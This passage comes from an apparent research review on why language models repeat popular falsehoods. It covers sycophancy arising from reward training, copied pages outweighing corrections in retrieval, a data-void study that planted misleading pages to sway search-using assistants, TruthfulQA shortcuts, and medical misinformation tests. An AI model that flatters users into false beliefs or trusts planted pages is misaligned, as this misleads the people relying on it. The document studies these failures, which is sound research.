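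Even a small preference can grow during training. Shapira and colleagues show that light training makes a model agree with false beliefs more often if agreeing answers score higher on average than corrections. Under stronger training, a few agreeing answers with extremely high scores can have the same effect, even when corrections score higher on average. In their experiments, higher scores for agreement were common and changed the models' behaviour in every setting they tried.

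But removing the preference from the data might not remove the behaviour. Sharma's team found that Claude 2 was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports that models also shift their answers towards claims attributed to other sources, often further than towards the user's own claims. Some apparent flattery may therefore be a general tendency to defer to whatever the prompt contains. A theoretical paper, *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (2026), shows that agreement can arise even when nobody rewards it. If users mostly check answers that surprise them, a company that wants its model to look reliable has an incentive to keep its answers close to what users already think.

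## Repeated claims in the pages a model reads while answering

Repetition can also influence an answer when an assistant reads web pages before it replies. Several pages that make the same claim can together outweigh a page that contradicts it, even though the model's weights stay fixed. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that searches for a quarter of general-knowledge questions return contradictory pages, even when the question is unambiguous.

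Pages that agree are often copies. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) searched 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 and found that 18.9 per cent had a near-copy at another outlet. Most copies came from news agencies, newspapers with the same owner or syndicated columns. A search can therefore return ten pages about an event that are based on only two or three pieces of reporting.

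### Sources against repetition

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, measured how much weight models give to a claim's source and how much to its repetition. They used fictional people, buildings and organisations, so a model could not know the right answer from training. They made 7,440 pairs of tables. Both tables in a pair described the same entity but differed in one detail, such as a date of birth. They asked 13 open models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, a multiple-choice question about that detail.

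The models answered first without sources and then with an invented source above each table. The source was a government agency, a local newspaper, a named person or a social media account such as @GrantedMortal7505. The team measured

preference = P(A with sources) − P(A without sources)

where P(A) is the probability a model gives to table A's answer. If this rises from 50 to 60 per cent when table A comes from a government agency and table B from a newspaper, the model's preference for government is 10 percentage points. Every pair appeared in both orders, because a model may favour an option for its position.

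All 13 models gave more weight to a table with a source than to one marked "No source available". Their combined ranking put government first, newspapers second and individuals last, and 11 of the 13 ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. All of them also tended to favour newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. So popularity can affect an answer even when each claim appears only once, even though the size of a source's audience doesn't show how accurate the source is.

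The team then set one government table against a rival claim from social media, which they presented in three ways:

| Support for the social media claim | Average change in preference |
|---|---|
| Two identical tables from two accounts | 33.9 points |
| One table that names both accounts | 6.2 points |
| Two identical tables from one account | 30.0 points |

The evidence is the same in the first two rows, where two accounts agree, but the change was more than five times as large when the table appeared twice. In the last row, only one account makes the claim and its table is repeated, so there is no majority, yet the change was nearly as large as in the first row. The models favoured the social media claim in both versions with a repeated table, but they still favoured the government's claim when a single table carried two names. Most of the apparent deference to a majority was therefore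 a response to repeated text.

Telling the models to assess the sources and ignore "simple repetition" weakened the effect, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. However, the experiment forced the models to choose between two equally plausible answers without reasoning first. In a separate test of source preferences, the team let the models reply that the question couldn't be answered, but most still chose one of the two claims more than half the time.

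### Training a model to disregard the copy

Schuster and colleagues also tried to remove the effect by fine-tuning Gemma 3 4B, one of the smallest models in the study. They kept an unchanged copy of the model as a "teacher" and trained a second copy, the "student", to match the teacher's probabilities. The teacher always saw each table once. The student saw the same tables, sometimes with one of them repeated. Its training loss was

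L = 0.2 × D(teacher, student without repetition) + 0.8 × D(teacher, student with repetition)

Here D measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The first term preserves the model's ordinary answers, and the second penalises any change that a repeated table causes.

Training used newspapers and named people, while the test used government agencies, social media accounts and entities the student had not seen. The prompt also included an instruction to consider credibility. When a repeated claim without a source contradicted a government table, the effect of repetition fell by 79.2 per cent, from 45.9 to 9.55 points. The method also changed source preferences. The student kept 72.5 per cent of its original preference for the government table. In the comparison with social media, the effect of repetition fell from 33.2 to 7.2 points, but the preference for government rose from 3.4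 to 9.1.

The student also can't improve on the teacher's judgments, so if the teacher gives too much weight to a large newspaper, the student learns to do the same. Schuster and colleagues note that deleting duplicates would have worked in their tidy setting, but that real collections of documents are harder to clean. They say they don't know whether the fine-tuning would work on such collections.

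### Copies, rewordings and separate reports

Other experiments suggest that some models give less weight to exact copies. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in most models a repeated message adds much less than its effect on first reading would predict. A copy's effect seems to depend on how independent it looks.

Metales and colleagues tested this with 80 false claims about invented people. Four models read news reports from made-up outlets and judged each claim true or false. The table shows the share of false claims they accepted:

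| Reports in the prompt | Llama 3.2 3B | phi4 14B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6% | 21% | 93% | 64% |
| Three copies, one outlet | 0% | 62% | 100% | 61% |
| Three copies, three outlets | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
| Three wordings, three outlets | 34% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Three copies, three outlets, with a note that they are one source | 74% | 82% | 79% | 0% |

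The models accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates, because they had little besides the reports to go on. Believing a single report was therefore not obviously a mistake, but it was a mistake to treat reprints of it as confirmation. Llama ignored three copies from one outlet but accepted most claims when the same text appeared under three names. In *Whose Facts Win?*, the same Llama model did respond to a table repeated by one account, but it had to choose between two rival claims there, while here it could reject the only claim it was given.

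Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted none of the claims once the researchers' note identified the copies as reprints, but web pages seldom supply that information. According to *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026), telling a model to count repeated evidence once can also make it give less weight to evidence that is not a copy.

Prior knowledge gave considerable protection against false claims. When the claims contradicted facts that models usually learn in training, phi4 accepted 7 per cent without any report and 24 per cent after three copies, far below the 90 per cent for invented people. This protection would not apply to a myth that a model learned in training, and repeated pages could reinforce the myth.

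On real controversies, paraphrases of one document can persuade a model more than separate documents do. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) uses web pages collected for 1,635 yes-or-no questions, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory. For 200 of these questions, four models read only documents that opposed their initial answers. Different documents changed 63 to 68 per cent of the answers, while paraphrases of one document changed 70 to 77 per cent. The comparison may favour paraphrases, because the average question had fewer than five documents on each side and a language model can produce unlimited paraphrases. When the prompt began with one document from each side, the models changed their answers less often and repetition had less influence. Different documents then had more effect than paraphrases on Llama 3.1 70B, the largest open model tested.

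Repetition does little when a model only has to find an answer in the text, not judge whether it is true. Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues (2026), in *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*, asked four small models about the invented events from *FictionalQA*. Llama 3.1 8B answered 72.6 per cent of questions correctly after reading one document, 72.1 per cent after five copies of it and 71.6 per cent after five paraphrases. With five documents from different genres, such as a news story and a blog post, it reached 87.8 per cent. Copies evidently don't help a model find a fact it has missed. They matter when it has to decide whether to believe a claim or choose between two claims.

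One remedy is to remove the copies before the model reads them. Metales and colleagues inserted claims into 15,084 real news articles and showed phi4 only one report from each group of copies. The share of false claims it accepted fell from around 60 per cent to 9 per cent, and it accepted only 2.4 percentage points fewer true ones. But text matching, which developers use to clean training corpora, found none of the copies that a language model had reworded. A second test, which checked whether a later report named any new people, places or organisations, caught most of the reworded copies, but it recognised only 17 per cent of the articles that journalists had based on a shared source.

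### Repeated posts in a simulated feed

People tend to rate a statement as more true if they have seen it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026), in *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, looked for it in models acting as social media users. Each model read five feeds of four posts, one of which appeared in every feed. It then rated that statement and three new ones from 1 to 7. The team collected 336,000 ratings, and the table shows how much higher or lower the repeated statements scored than new ones:

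| Model | Truth | Importance | Interest | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | +0.98 | +0.61 | +0.08 | +0.70 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +1.01 | +1.18 | +0.53 | +0.38 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.11 | −0.32 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.26 | −0.08 |

Only Gemma's ratings clearly fit the illusory truth effect, because repetition raised its truth ratings more than its ratings on any other scale. Qwen rated repeated statements higher on every scale, with the largest increase for importance, which suggests a general response to familiar text. Llama's truth ratings hardly rose, and the small change for GPT-5-nano was not statistically significant.

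The differences make a result from one model a poor guide to another. All four are small, though, and the other posts in the feed accounted for about as much of the variation in ratings as the statement itself. The experiment also compared five exposures with none, so it can't show how much of the increase a single exposure would have produced.

### When almost nobody has written a serious answer

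A search can also fail because there is too little text. In May 2024, Google introduced AI Overviews to everyone in the United States, placing machine-written answers above the search results. Users soon shared answers that advised eating rocks and putting glue on pizza.

Google said that hardly anyone had searched for "How many rocks should I eat?" before the screenshots spread, and that few websites had serious content on the question. It called this a "data void", meaning a subject with little good material. There was a satirical article on the question, and a geological software company had a copy on its website. The system found one of the few matching pages and linked to it. As with Alexa's penny challenge, the answer followed its source closely but left out the context readers needed to interpret it.

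404 Media's *Google Is Paying Reddit $60 Million for Fucksmith* traced the glue answer to an 11-year-old post by a single Reddit user, who suggested adding "about 1/8 cup of non-toxic glue" to pizza sauce. Google didn't call this a data void, and there is plenty of serious writing about pizza. The system probably failed to recognise a joke that matched the question unusually well.

Google responded by limiting satire, restricting forum posts in answers that could mislead, and no longer showing overviews for nonsensical questions. Requiring several sources for each answer would have blocked both mistakes, but reprints of the same text could meet that requirement unless the system also checked whether the sources were independent.

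A data void also makes deliberate deception possible. In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) published one misleading page on each of 56 subjects with little reliable coverage, then questioned ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro. The planted page appeared in 31 per cent of responses, and the assistants attached a warning to only 26.8 per cent of the material they cited or used. Sceptical questions reduced the success rate only slightly.

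### Before and after a fact-check

During breaking news, a rumour may spread across many pages before anyone publishes a correction. NewsGuard's *AI False Claim Monitor* (2025), a regular test of chatbots by a company that rates news sources, recorded false claims or non-answers in 40 per cent of responses in June 2025 and 25 per cent in July. NewsGuard suggested that July simply had fewer fast-moving events, whereas in June the news had spread faster than the fact-checks that chatbots could find.

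Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, tested this more directly by asking chatbots about false claims and fake images before and after publishing its own articles on them. In an analysis released on 28 August, it reported that multiple models gave misinformation at both stages. The earlier errors may have occurred simply because the fact-checks did not exist yet. The later errors show that publishing a fact-check isn't enough to prevent misinformation. The search may have missed the article, or the model may have given it too little weight.

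Results published the same month were more favourable. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) used 30 questions about false stories that China, Iran and Russia had promoted since December 2025, and found that the chatbots did "surprisingly well". NewsGuard had already fact-checked these stories, so the chatbots may have had more corrections to find than they would for a rumour a few hours old.

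In a later project, Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, researchers asked leading chatbots 22 questions every day for ten weeks. None of the chatbots repeated the central falsehood behind some of the more sensitive questions on civic matters such as voter ID and asylum support, but they sometimes presented outdated rules and figures as current. Repetition may contribute to such errors, because an old figure can remain on many more pages than its replacement, but the project didn't examine the pages behind the answers.

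## How often models repeat popular falsehoods and unsafe advice

Full Fact's daily questions concerned current rules and events. The best-known test of older, more settled myths is *TruthfulQA*, which Lin and colleagues designed in 2021 to provoke imitative falsehoods. Neither *TruthfulQA* nor any later test shows how often models repeat popular falsehoods in general, because scores depend heavily on which questions researchers choose and how they word them.

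### TruthfulQA in 2021

The test has 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law, finance and politics. Lin's team first wrote questions that some people would answer falsely and tried them on the largest version of GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters. They discarded the questions it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then used what they had learned about the model's weaknesses to write 380 more, which they did not test on it.

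An answer counted as truthful if it asserted nothing false, so "No comment" was a truthful answer to every question. GPT-3 did best with a prompt that encouraged it to be truthful. With that prompt, it answered 58 per cent of the questions truthfully, but only 21 per cent of its answers were both truthful and informative. The human scores, 94 per cent truthful and 87 per cent both truthful and informative, came from one person who answered 250 of the questions with internet access.

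The 58 per cent does not measure how often GPT-3 told the truth in ordinary use, because more than half of the questions had passed a filter that removed questions that were easy for the model, and none came from real users. The reference answers are also open to some dispute. An outside researcher who chose between a true and a false answer to 100 of the questions disagreed with Lin's team on 7 of them.

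### Why larger models did worse

Larger language models generally scored lower on *TruthfulQA*, although they score higher on most other tests. Among the GPT-Neo models and their successor GPT-J, the largest was 17 per cent less truthful than one a sixtieth of its size. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest GPT-3 model predicted seven years of bad luck, while a small one replied that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light.

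Larger models fit their training text more closely, so imitation would explain their worse results if most training passages about broken mirrors mention bad luck. But larger models also gave more informative answers, and an answer with more information has more chances to include something false. To test whether this explained the results, Lin's team had the models assign probabilities to fixed true and false answers instead of writing their own. The larger models still did worse, and no model did significantly better than guessing.

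The filter could also have produced the trend, since the team had used it to find questions that the largest GPT-3 model got wrong. But the GPT-Neo models, which weren't used in the filtering, showed the same trend. The team then changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, and the larger models did better on these versions. Rewording the original questions without changing their meaning made little difference to the scores, so odd phrasing probably doesn't explain most of the false answers.

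These checks support the explanation that models imitate falsehoods in their training text, but they do not measure that imitation. Lin and colleagues did not count how often each falsehood and its correction appeared in the training text, although the corpus used to train GPT-Neo is public.

### Later scores

The trend has since disappeared. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, published by the test's creators in January 2025, reports that the most capable models now often score highest. The best model tested, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was probably close to human performance on a new version with two options per question. Scores also seemed to improve with size among base models, so post-training can't fully explain the reversal. Post-training does seem to help, though, because assistants scored well above base models that did equally well on general tests.

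Both trends could be right if models' answers follow the recall curve fitted to scholarly references, because rare corrections would then gain on common myths only once models were large enough. Larger models may also be better at recognising that a test question calls for the scientific answer rather than the folk one. Nobody has shown whether either of these caused the reversal.

*Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) reports that the highest score on one public leaderboard in May 2026 was 66.9 per cent, for Granite 3.3 8B Instruct. That model has only 8 billion parameters, so the leaderboard is a poor guide to what the strongest models can do.

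### Guessable answers and public questions

Each question in the original multiple-choice version of *TruthfulQA* has one correct answer and several wrong ones. Many researchers showed a model all the options at once and asked it to choose. Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja pointed out that a model could then often find the answer without knowing the subject. If three options state the same myth in different words, none of them can be the only correct answer, so the option that differs is a good guess.

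The test's creators responded with the two-option version. Nearly all the models they tested scored higher on it than on the original, which the creators took as a sign that the extra options had not done much to reveal the correct answer. This is weak evidence, because random guessing gets half the questions right with two options and far fewer with five or six.

The new version also has shortcuts. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-4B, on half of the answer pairs without showing it the questions. It picked the correct answer in 83 per cent of the remaining pairs. Part of this success may reflect real knowledge, since a model can identify the claim that cracking knuckles causes arthritis as false without seeing the question.

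Namjoo's team gave a simple classifier only six features of each answer, such as its length, amount of hedging and number of negations, so that it could not rely on knowledge of the facts. The classifier still got 68.9 per cent right, and 62.5 per cent without the negation count. According to the project's web page, *Judging by the Cover*, 25 per cent of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6 per cent of the false ones. That imbalance is natural in a test of misconceptions, where the right answer is often "no", but it means that a model can raise its score by denying things.

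The researchers then removed the pairs that contributed most to these patterns. This left 476 of the 790 pairs, and the classifier got only 52.2 per cent of them right. Fourteen open models ranked in much the same order on the smaller set as on the full one, with a rank correlation of 0.915. The flaw therefore affects what a score means more than how these models rank.

Stylistic differences between true and false answers matter more when developers train on the questions. Namjoo's team trained classifiers on the full question set and tested them on 131 new misconceptions whose false answers had features typical of true ones, such as opening with "No". A classifier built on Llama 3.2 3B got 26.7 per cent right, far below chance, so it had learned to judge answers by their style. When trained on the cleaned set instead, it got 45 per cent right.

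The questions and answers have been on a public website since 2021, so later models' pretraining data may also include them. The test's creators add that developers may use *TruthfulQA*, or questions like it, as a target during post-training. A high score could then show that a model has learned to correct the myths in the test, which is useful but reveals little about how it handles other myths.

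### Belief in psychological myths

Koopman and Zuccon (2025), in *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths*, compared models with people. They used 50 claims from a 2009 book on popular psychology, such as that handwriting reveals personality or that people use only 10 per cent of their brains. Each model said whether a claim was true or false and then explained its answer. The human results came from earlier research, in which people believed 51 or 63 per cent of the myths, depending on the group.

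With a neutral prompt, the models' answers affirmed between 8 and 24 per cent of the myths. The share was generally lowest when the user began with "I'm very sceptical of" and highest with "I truly believe".

The team also gave the models short passages to read with each question. A language model had written them to argue either for the myth or against it:

| Model | Myths believed, no passage | After a passage against the myth | After a passage for the myth |
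|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8% | 0% | 51% |
| Llama 4 17B | 8% | 0% | 4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 22% | 0% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 24% | 8% | 41% |

One supporting passage was enough to make Llama 3.3 accept about as many myths as the more credulous group of people, but it had little effect on Llama 4. Koopman and Zuccon conclude that models learn both sides of these disputes in training, so their answers can depend on which side the prompt brings out. An ordinary web search had a smaller effect. When each model read the top passage from a large collection of web text, Llama 4's rate of accepting myths fell from 8 per cent to zero, but Gemini's rose from 8 to 10 per cent.

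A serious weakness of the comparison with people is that the correct answer to all 50 items was "false", so a model inclined to reject any bold claim would score well without knowing any psychology. Including surprising but true statements would have exposed this tendency. The list also includes statements that some experts would defend in part, such as the claim that psychiatric labels stigmatise people.

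Even so, the models clearly did not endorse the myths in proportion to how many people believe them. Koopman and Zuccon say it is difficult to tell why. The training text may have contained more refutations than endorsements, since people who write about these myths often do so to debunk them, or post-training may have made the models more likely to reject them. The developers of most of these models do not publish their training data, so the researchers could not check.

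### Expert ratings of medical answers

An answer to a request for advice, such as "Which supplements are best for overall health?", can do harm without stating a well-known myth. Nicholas Tiller and colleagues used such questions in *Generative artificial intelligence-driven chatbots and medical misinformation* (*BMJ Open*, April 2026). The publisher's summary, BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, describes 50 prompts on cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. The team put them to five chatbots in February 2025 and had experts rate the 250 answers.

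An answer was problematic if it could plausibly lead a member of the public to ineffective treatment, or to harm if followed without professional guidance. The experts rated 30 per cent of the answers somewhat problematic and about 20 per cent highly problematic. The team acknowledges that these figures may overstate the problem in everyday use, because they worded the prompts to push the chatbots towards misinformation.

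The models were also old by the time the results appeared. Hedrih (2026), in *AI chatbots fail medical misinformation test, returning inaccurate and fabricated advice*, lists them as Gemini 2.0, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3, Grok 2 and the November 2022 version of ChatGPT 3.5. The publisher's summary says that 29 of Grok's 50 answers (58 per cent) were highly problematic, but ScienceAlert gives 58 per cent as the share with any problem. ScienceAlert's version is more likely, because only 49 of all 250 answers were highly problematic and the chatbots didn't differ significantly in overall quality.

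Of those 49 answers, 40 came from open-ended prompts, which typically asked for a list. A closed question such as "Does 5G cause cancer?" contains a claim that the chatbot can reject. Someone who asks for the best supplements assumes that some are worth taking, and a chatbot can fill the list with whatever people commonly take. Popular practice could easily become advice this way, but the experts rated the answers without investigating where they came from.

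McNeil (2026), who founded the fact-checking service Metafact, blames popularity in *Where does AI overstate the evidence on health?*. About a quarter of the answers on vaccines and cancer were problematic, compared with about two thirds on stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. McNeil argues that the second group has patchy research and loud online discussion. But if the same subjects have both, the comparison cannot show which lowered the ratings. McNeil also cites a review of 1,567 health treatments in which only about one in ten had high-certainty evidence for its main outcome. A chatbot could therefore overstate the case for a supplement simply because it was trained on confident conclusions from small trials. McNeil did not count the online discussion or the trials in any training corpus.

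Tests with other questions give very different rates. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* cites work by Draelos and colleagues on patients' requests for medical advice. The share of problematic answers ranged from 21.6 per cent for Claude to 43.2 per cent for Llama, and the share of unsafe answers from 5 per cent for Claude to 13 per cent for Llama and GPT-4o.

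Newer models have not eliminated the problem. In August 2026, *Safety, accuracy, empathy, reliability, and readability of large language model chatbot responses* reported on 290 answers to questions about vegetarian and vegan diets. The answers were broadly useful, but all five chatbots gave some potentially harmful content. A November 2026 study of chatbot answers about a wrist injury, *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information*, had better results. Reviewers found an inaccurate or misleading statement in 8 of 44 answers, four from Microsoft's Copilot and four from Gemini 3.5 Flash. They found no such statements from ChatGPT 5.5 or Perplexity, and no potentially harmful advice from any of the four chatbots.

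The wrist study had only 11 answers from each chatbot, too few to detect an uncommon error. Strong popular beliefs are also much less common about wrist cartilage than about diet, so the contrast in results would fit an effect of popularity. But the studies used different questions and different standards for harm, so this evidence is only suggestive.

### Links to stem-cell clinics

Jeremy Snyder and colleagues at Simon Fraser University examined the sources that six chatbots cited when asked whether stem cells could help with autism, Alzheimer's disease and cerebral palsy. They ran 540 queries for five cities in Europe and North America, which produced 5,025 links (Simon Fraser University, *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice*, 2026).

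Businesses selling treatments accounted for 23.4 per cent of the links, and government and other public institutions for 3.7 per cent. The share of links to businesses differed enormously between chatbots:

| Chatbot | Links to for-profit providers |
|---|---|
| Llama | 53% |
| Gemini | 28% |
| ChatGPT | 24% |
| DeepSeek | 8% |
| Claude | 4% |
| Grok | 0.8% |

The university's announcement, dated 5 November 2026, gives no version numbers. Snyder says that many of the stem-cell businesses make unsupported claims about treating these conditions. But a chatbot may cite a clinic's page for an accurate sentence or to criticise it, so a link to one of these businesses is not necessarily bad advice. Similarly, Grok's low figure doesn't show that its advice was sound.

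About 17 per cent of the commercial links led to clinics that offer a behavioural therapy for autism but do not sell stem cells. The researchers believe that these clinics wrote pages about stem cells just so that they would appear in related searches. If so, the number of pages on the subject partly reflects what is profitable to publish. This problem arises in retrieval, so the study can't show what the chatbots had learned about stem cells in training.

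### The sodium bromide case

A statement that is true in one setting can also harm a patient in another. In August 2025, Audrey Eichenberger, Stephen Thielke and Adam Van Buskirk described such a patient in *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence*. A 60-year-old man had read about the harms of table salt (sodium chloride) and wanted to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it in place of salt for three months.

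The man arrived at a hospital convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him, and soon began to hallucinate. His blood contained 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre, compared with a normal upper limit of about 7. He spent three weeks in hospital.

Bromide can replace chloride in some cleaning products and chemical processes, but making that substitution in food is dangerous. The doctors never saw the man's conversation with ChatGPT, so they couldn't tell exactly what answer he had received. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide and a note that the context mattered, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know.

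The case doesn't show that popularity was the cause. Hardly anyone recommends bromide as a seasoning, and the doctors had no count of the claims about it in the training text. The failure is more like the hangover example, because the right answer depended on what the person intended to do.

### Children and viral challenges

No published test appears to measure how often current assistants suggest dangerous viral challenges to children. In 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, had researchers pose as 13-year-olds and ask ChatGPT for harmful material about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. A model that refuses such openly dangerous requests might still suggest a dangerous challenge to a child who, like Livdahl's daughter, asks only for a challenge.

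A useful test would give an assistant innocent requests of this kind many times, with and without a stated age, and with web search on and off. It would also have to distinguish suggesting a stunt from warning about it. Until someone runs such a test, the penny challenge is an anecdote about a 2021 product and can't show how often today's assistants suggest dangerous stunts.

### Tracing an answer to popularity

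A false answer can come from a common claim in the training data, a single retrieved page, a leading question or a gap in the model's knowledge. To show that popularity caused it, researchers need to know how often the claim and its rivals appear in the training data, which requires an open corpus. *Infini-gram*, a search tool that Jiacheng Liu and colleagues released in 2024, sorts the suffixes of a corpus of trillions of tokens and can then count how often a phrase occurs in a fraction of a second. *OLMoTrace*, released in 2025, uses the same method to find long stretches of an OLMo model's answer that occur word for word in its training data, which the developers publish.

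Both tools match wording, so they miss paraphrases and count rebuttals that repeat the claim. Researchers therefore have to search for many wordings and read a sample of the matches. If they find 1,000 passages and read 200 at random, and 120 of those assert the myth, the estimate is 600 assertions, with a 95 per cent margin of error of about 70. A matching passage shows that the model could have learned the claim there, but it doesn't show that the model would have answered differently without it.

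The next step is to compare common and rare claims. Let F be the number of passages that assert a falsehood, T the number that assert the truth, and p the probability that the model gives the false answer instead of the true one. Researchers can then fit

ln(p/(1 − p)) = a + b ln(F/T)

Perfect frequency matching gives a = 0 and b = 1. If relative frequency has no influence, b is 0. An assistant trained to be truthful might have a negative a and still have a positive b. If a were −2 and b were 0.5, for example, it would answer falsely 12 per cent of the time when the two sides were equally common, and 38 per cent of the time when the falsehood was 20 times as common. An average score on a test of myths would not show this dependence on frequency.

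The claims have to be alike in other ways, such as subject, plausibility and length. People repeat myths partly because they sound plausible, and a model or a human judge might favour a plausible claim even if it is rare. Researchers can reduce this problem by matching claims, but they can't be sure they have thought of every difference.

Retraining gives stronger evidence. Researchers remove the passages that assert the falsehood, replace them with the same amount of unrelated text, and retrain the model. If the false answer becomes much rarer while answers to matched questions stay the same, the passages helped cause the false answer. Researchers can also restore different numbers of passages to see whether the false answer becomes more common as more are restored.

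None of the tests of myths or advice in this section meets that standard. *TruthfulQA* comes closest, because its reworded and altered questions make phrasing an unlikely explanation, but it includes neither document counts nor retraining. The psychological-myths study and the medical tests measured only answers, and the Simon Fraser study counted links instead of training passages. Kandpal's experiment combined document counts with retraining, but it studied correct answers to trivia questions, and its counts included many irrelevant documents. The experiments that planted false capitals or invented biographies controlled the number of exposures. They show that repeated text can change what a model says, but not how many of the false answers people get from a finished assistant have that cause.

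## Methods for separating what is widely said from what is advisable

Developers can try to prevent popularity errors without tracing each one to its cause. They can change the training data, influence how much a model learns from each source, change how an answer is chosen from the possible ones, or write rules about what an assistant should recommend. Most of the methods researchers have measured target truth or openly harmful text, and written rules are so far the main way of addressing what is advisable.

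### Labelling documents by source

Pretraining normally shows a model the text of a document but not where it came from. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put a label naming the source website in front of each document, for example "URL: en.wikipedia.org". The loss counted only the document's tokens, so the model learned to use the label but not to predict it. They left the labels out for the last 10 per cent of training so that the model would also work without them.

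A label like this gives the model a context that it would otherwise have to guess. Without one, the best predictor averages over the sources that might be speaking:

P(answer | question) = Σ P(source | question) × P(answer | question, source)

In the earlier example of medical and casual pages, the true answer had a probability of 83 per cent in a medical context and 7 per cent in a casual one. If a question fits both contexts equally well, the true answer's probability is 45 per cent, and adding the name of a medical site to the prompt would raise it to 83. But naming a site only makes the model more likely to repeat what that site usually publishes, including any myths.

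A model with 1.6 billion parameters, trained on 160 billion tokens of labelled text, averaged 56.7 per cent on ten tests, compared with 55.7 per cent without labels. Without labels, it took 240 billion tokens to match the higher average. On *TruthfulQA*, adding labels raised the score from 35.2 to 38.5 per cent, but training on the extra text without labels raised it to 37.8, so little of the gain is specific to truth. Each figure comes from a single training run.

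The label used at answering time also affected accuracy. On a test of common sense, the model scored 54.7 per cent with no label, 53.6 with the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts, and 60.9 with the address of a trivia site. The method takes almost no extra work, because web archives already record the address of each page. It fails badly without the final unlabelled stage. A model trained only on labelled text averaged 50.3 per cent when tested without labels.

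Replacing every site name with a random string gave the same average of 56.7. The names evidently helped by showing which documents belonged together, and the reputation of a name like Wikipedia added nothing measurable. Later papers differ on which other labels help. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) reports that web addresses speed up training while quality scores and topic labels do not. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that quality scores help if they are fine-grained, but that combining them with addresses adds nothing.

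### When labels make answers worse

A model trained with labels can come to depend on them. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, showed this with strings from artificial grammars. Each grammar was the result of five either-or choices, and the labels revealed some or all of those choices. Half of the training strings had their labels hidden. The team then gave the models the beginning of a string, without labels, and checked whether they could finish it grammatically:

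| Choices revealed in training | 5-token prompt | 10-token prompt | 25-token prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 83% | 82% |
| Three | 7% | 88% | 88% |
| All five | 0% | 74% | 83% |

The labelled models could infer the grammar from a long prompt, and then did about as well as the unlabelled one or better, but they could not infer it from a short prompt. The short-prompt result is worrying for popular myths, because people tend to ask about them briefly. "Is it bad to crack your knuckles?" gives few clues about whether a doctor or a grandmother should answer. However, real words carry more information than the symbols of an artificial grammar, and these models did not have the unlabelled final stage that Gao's had.

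Models can also learn to trust labels too much. *Correct Labels Are Not Enough* (2026) trained models on questions where a label marked one of the options, and varied how often that option was correct. The more reliable the label was in training, the more often the models later followed a misleading one. A label for the right answer is a much stronger hint than a label for the source, but a model that has learned to trust a good source has the same problem when that source is wrong.

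*The SMeL Test* (2025) offers a way to check whether a model uses source labels sensibly. In one task, the model receives a factual question and a document that answers it but comes from a plainly untrustworthy source, such as fan fiction. The model should decline to answer rather than repeat what the document says. Running this test on models trained with and without labels would show whether labels teach them to discount bad sources or only to imitate different kinds of site.

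### Tagging text by quality

An older method labels text by how desirable it is. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) used software to score every sentence of the training text and put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of it. The model learned from both kinds of sentence, and when it generated output, the software started the text with the "good" marker. In a model with 124 million parameters, the average toxicity score of the output fell by 92 per cent, from 0.0141 to 0.0011, and the model kept most of its general ability. The method worked much less well when applied only at the end of training, as fine-tuning.

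The team tested offensive language, personal data and the style of Python code, all of which software can score. Nobody has a comparable scorer for popular falsehoods. It would have to identify false sentences, and a developer who had one could apply it directly to the model's answers. Scoring individual sentences worked better than scoring whole documents, but it leaves out the surrounding text. A scorer given only Alexa's sentence about the penny, without the warning that followed, could easily have marked it "good".

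### Rewriting and deleting harmful text

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) changed the harmful text itself. Two classifiers scored each web document for harm from 0 to 5, and the team used the higher score. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters then rewrote harmful documents to explain the risks. Its instructions required every sentence to be safe when read on its own. If the article about the outlet challenge had met that requirement, no system could have quoted a sentence from it and lost the warning.

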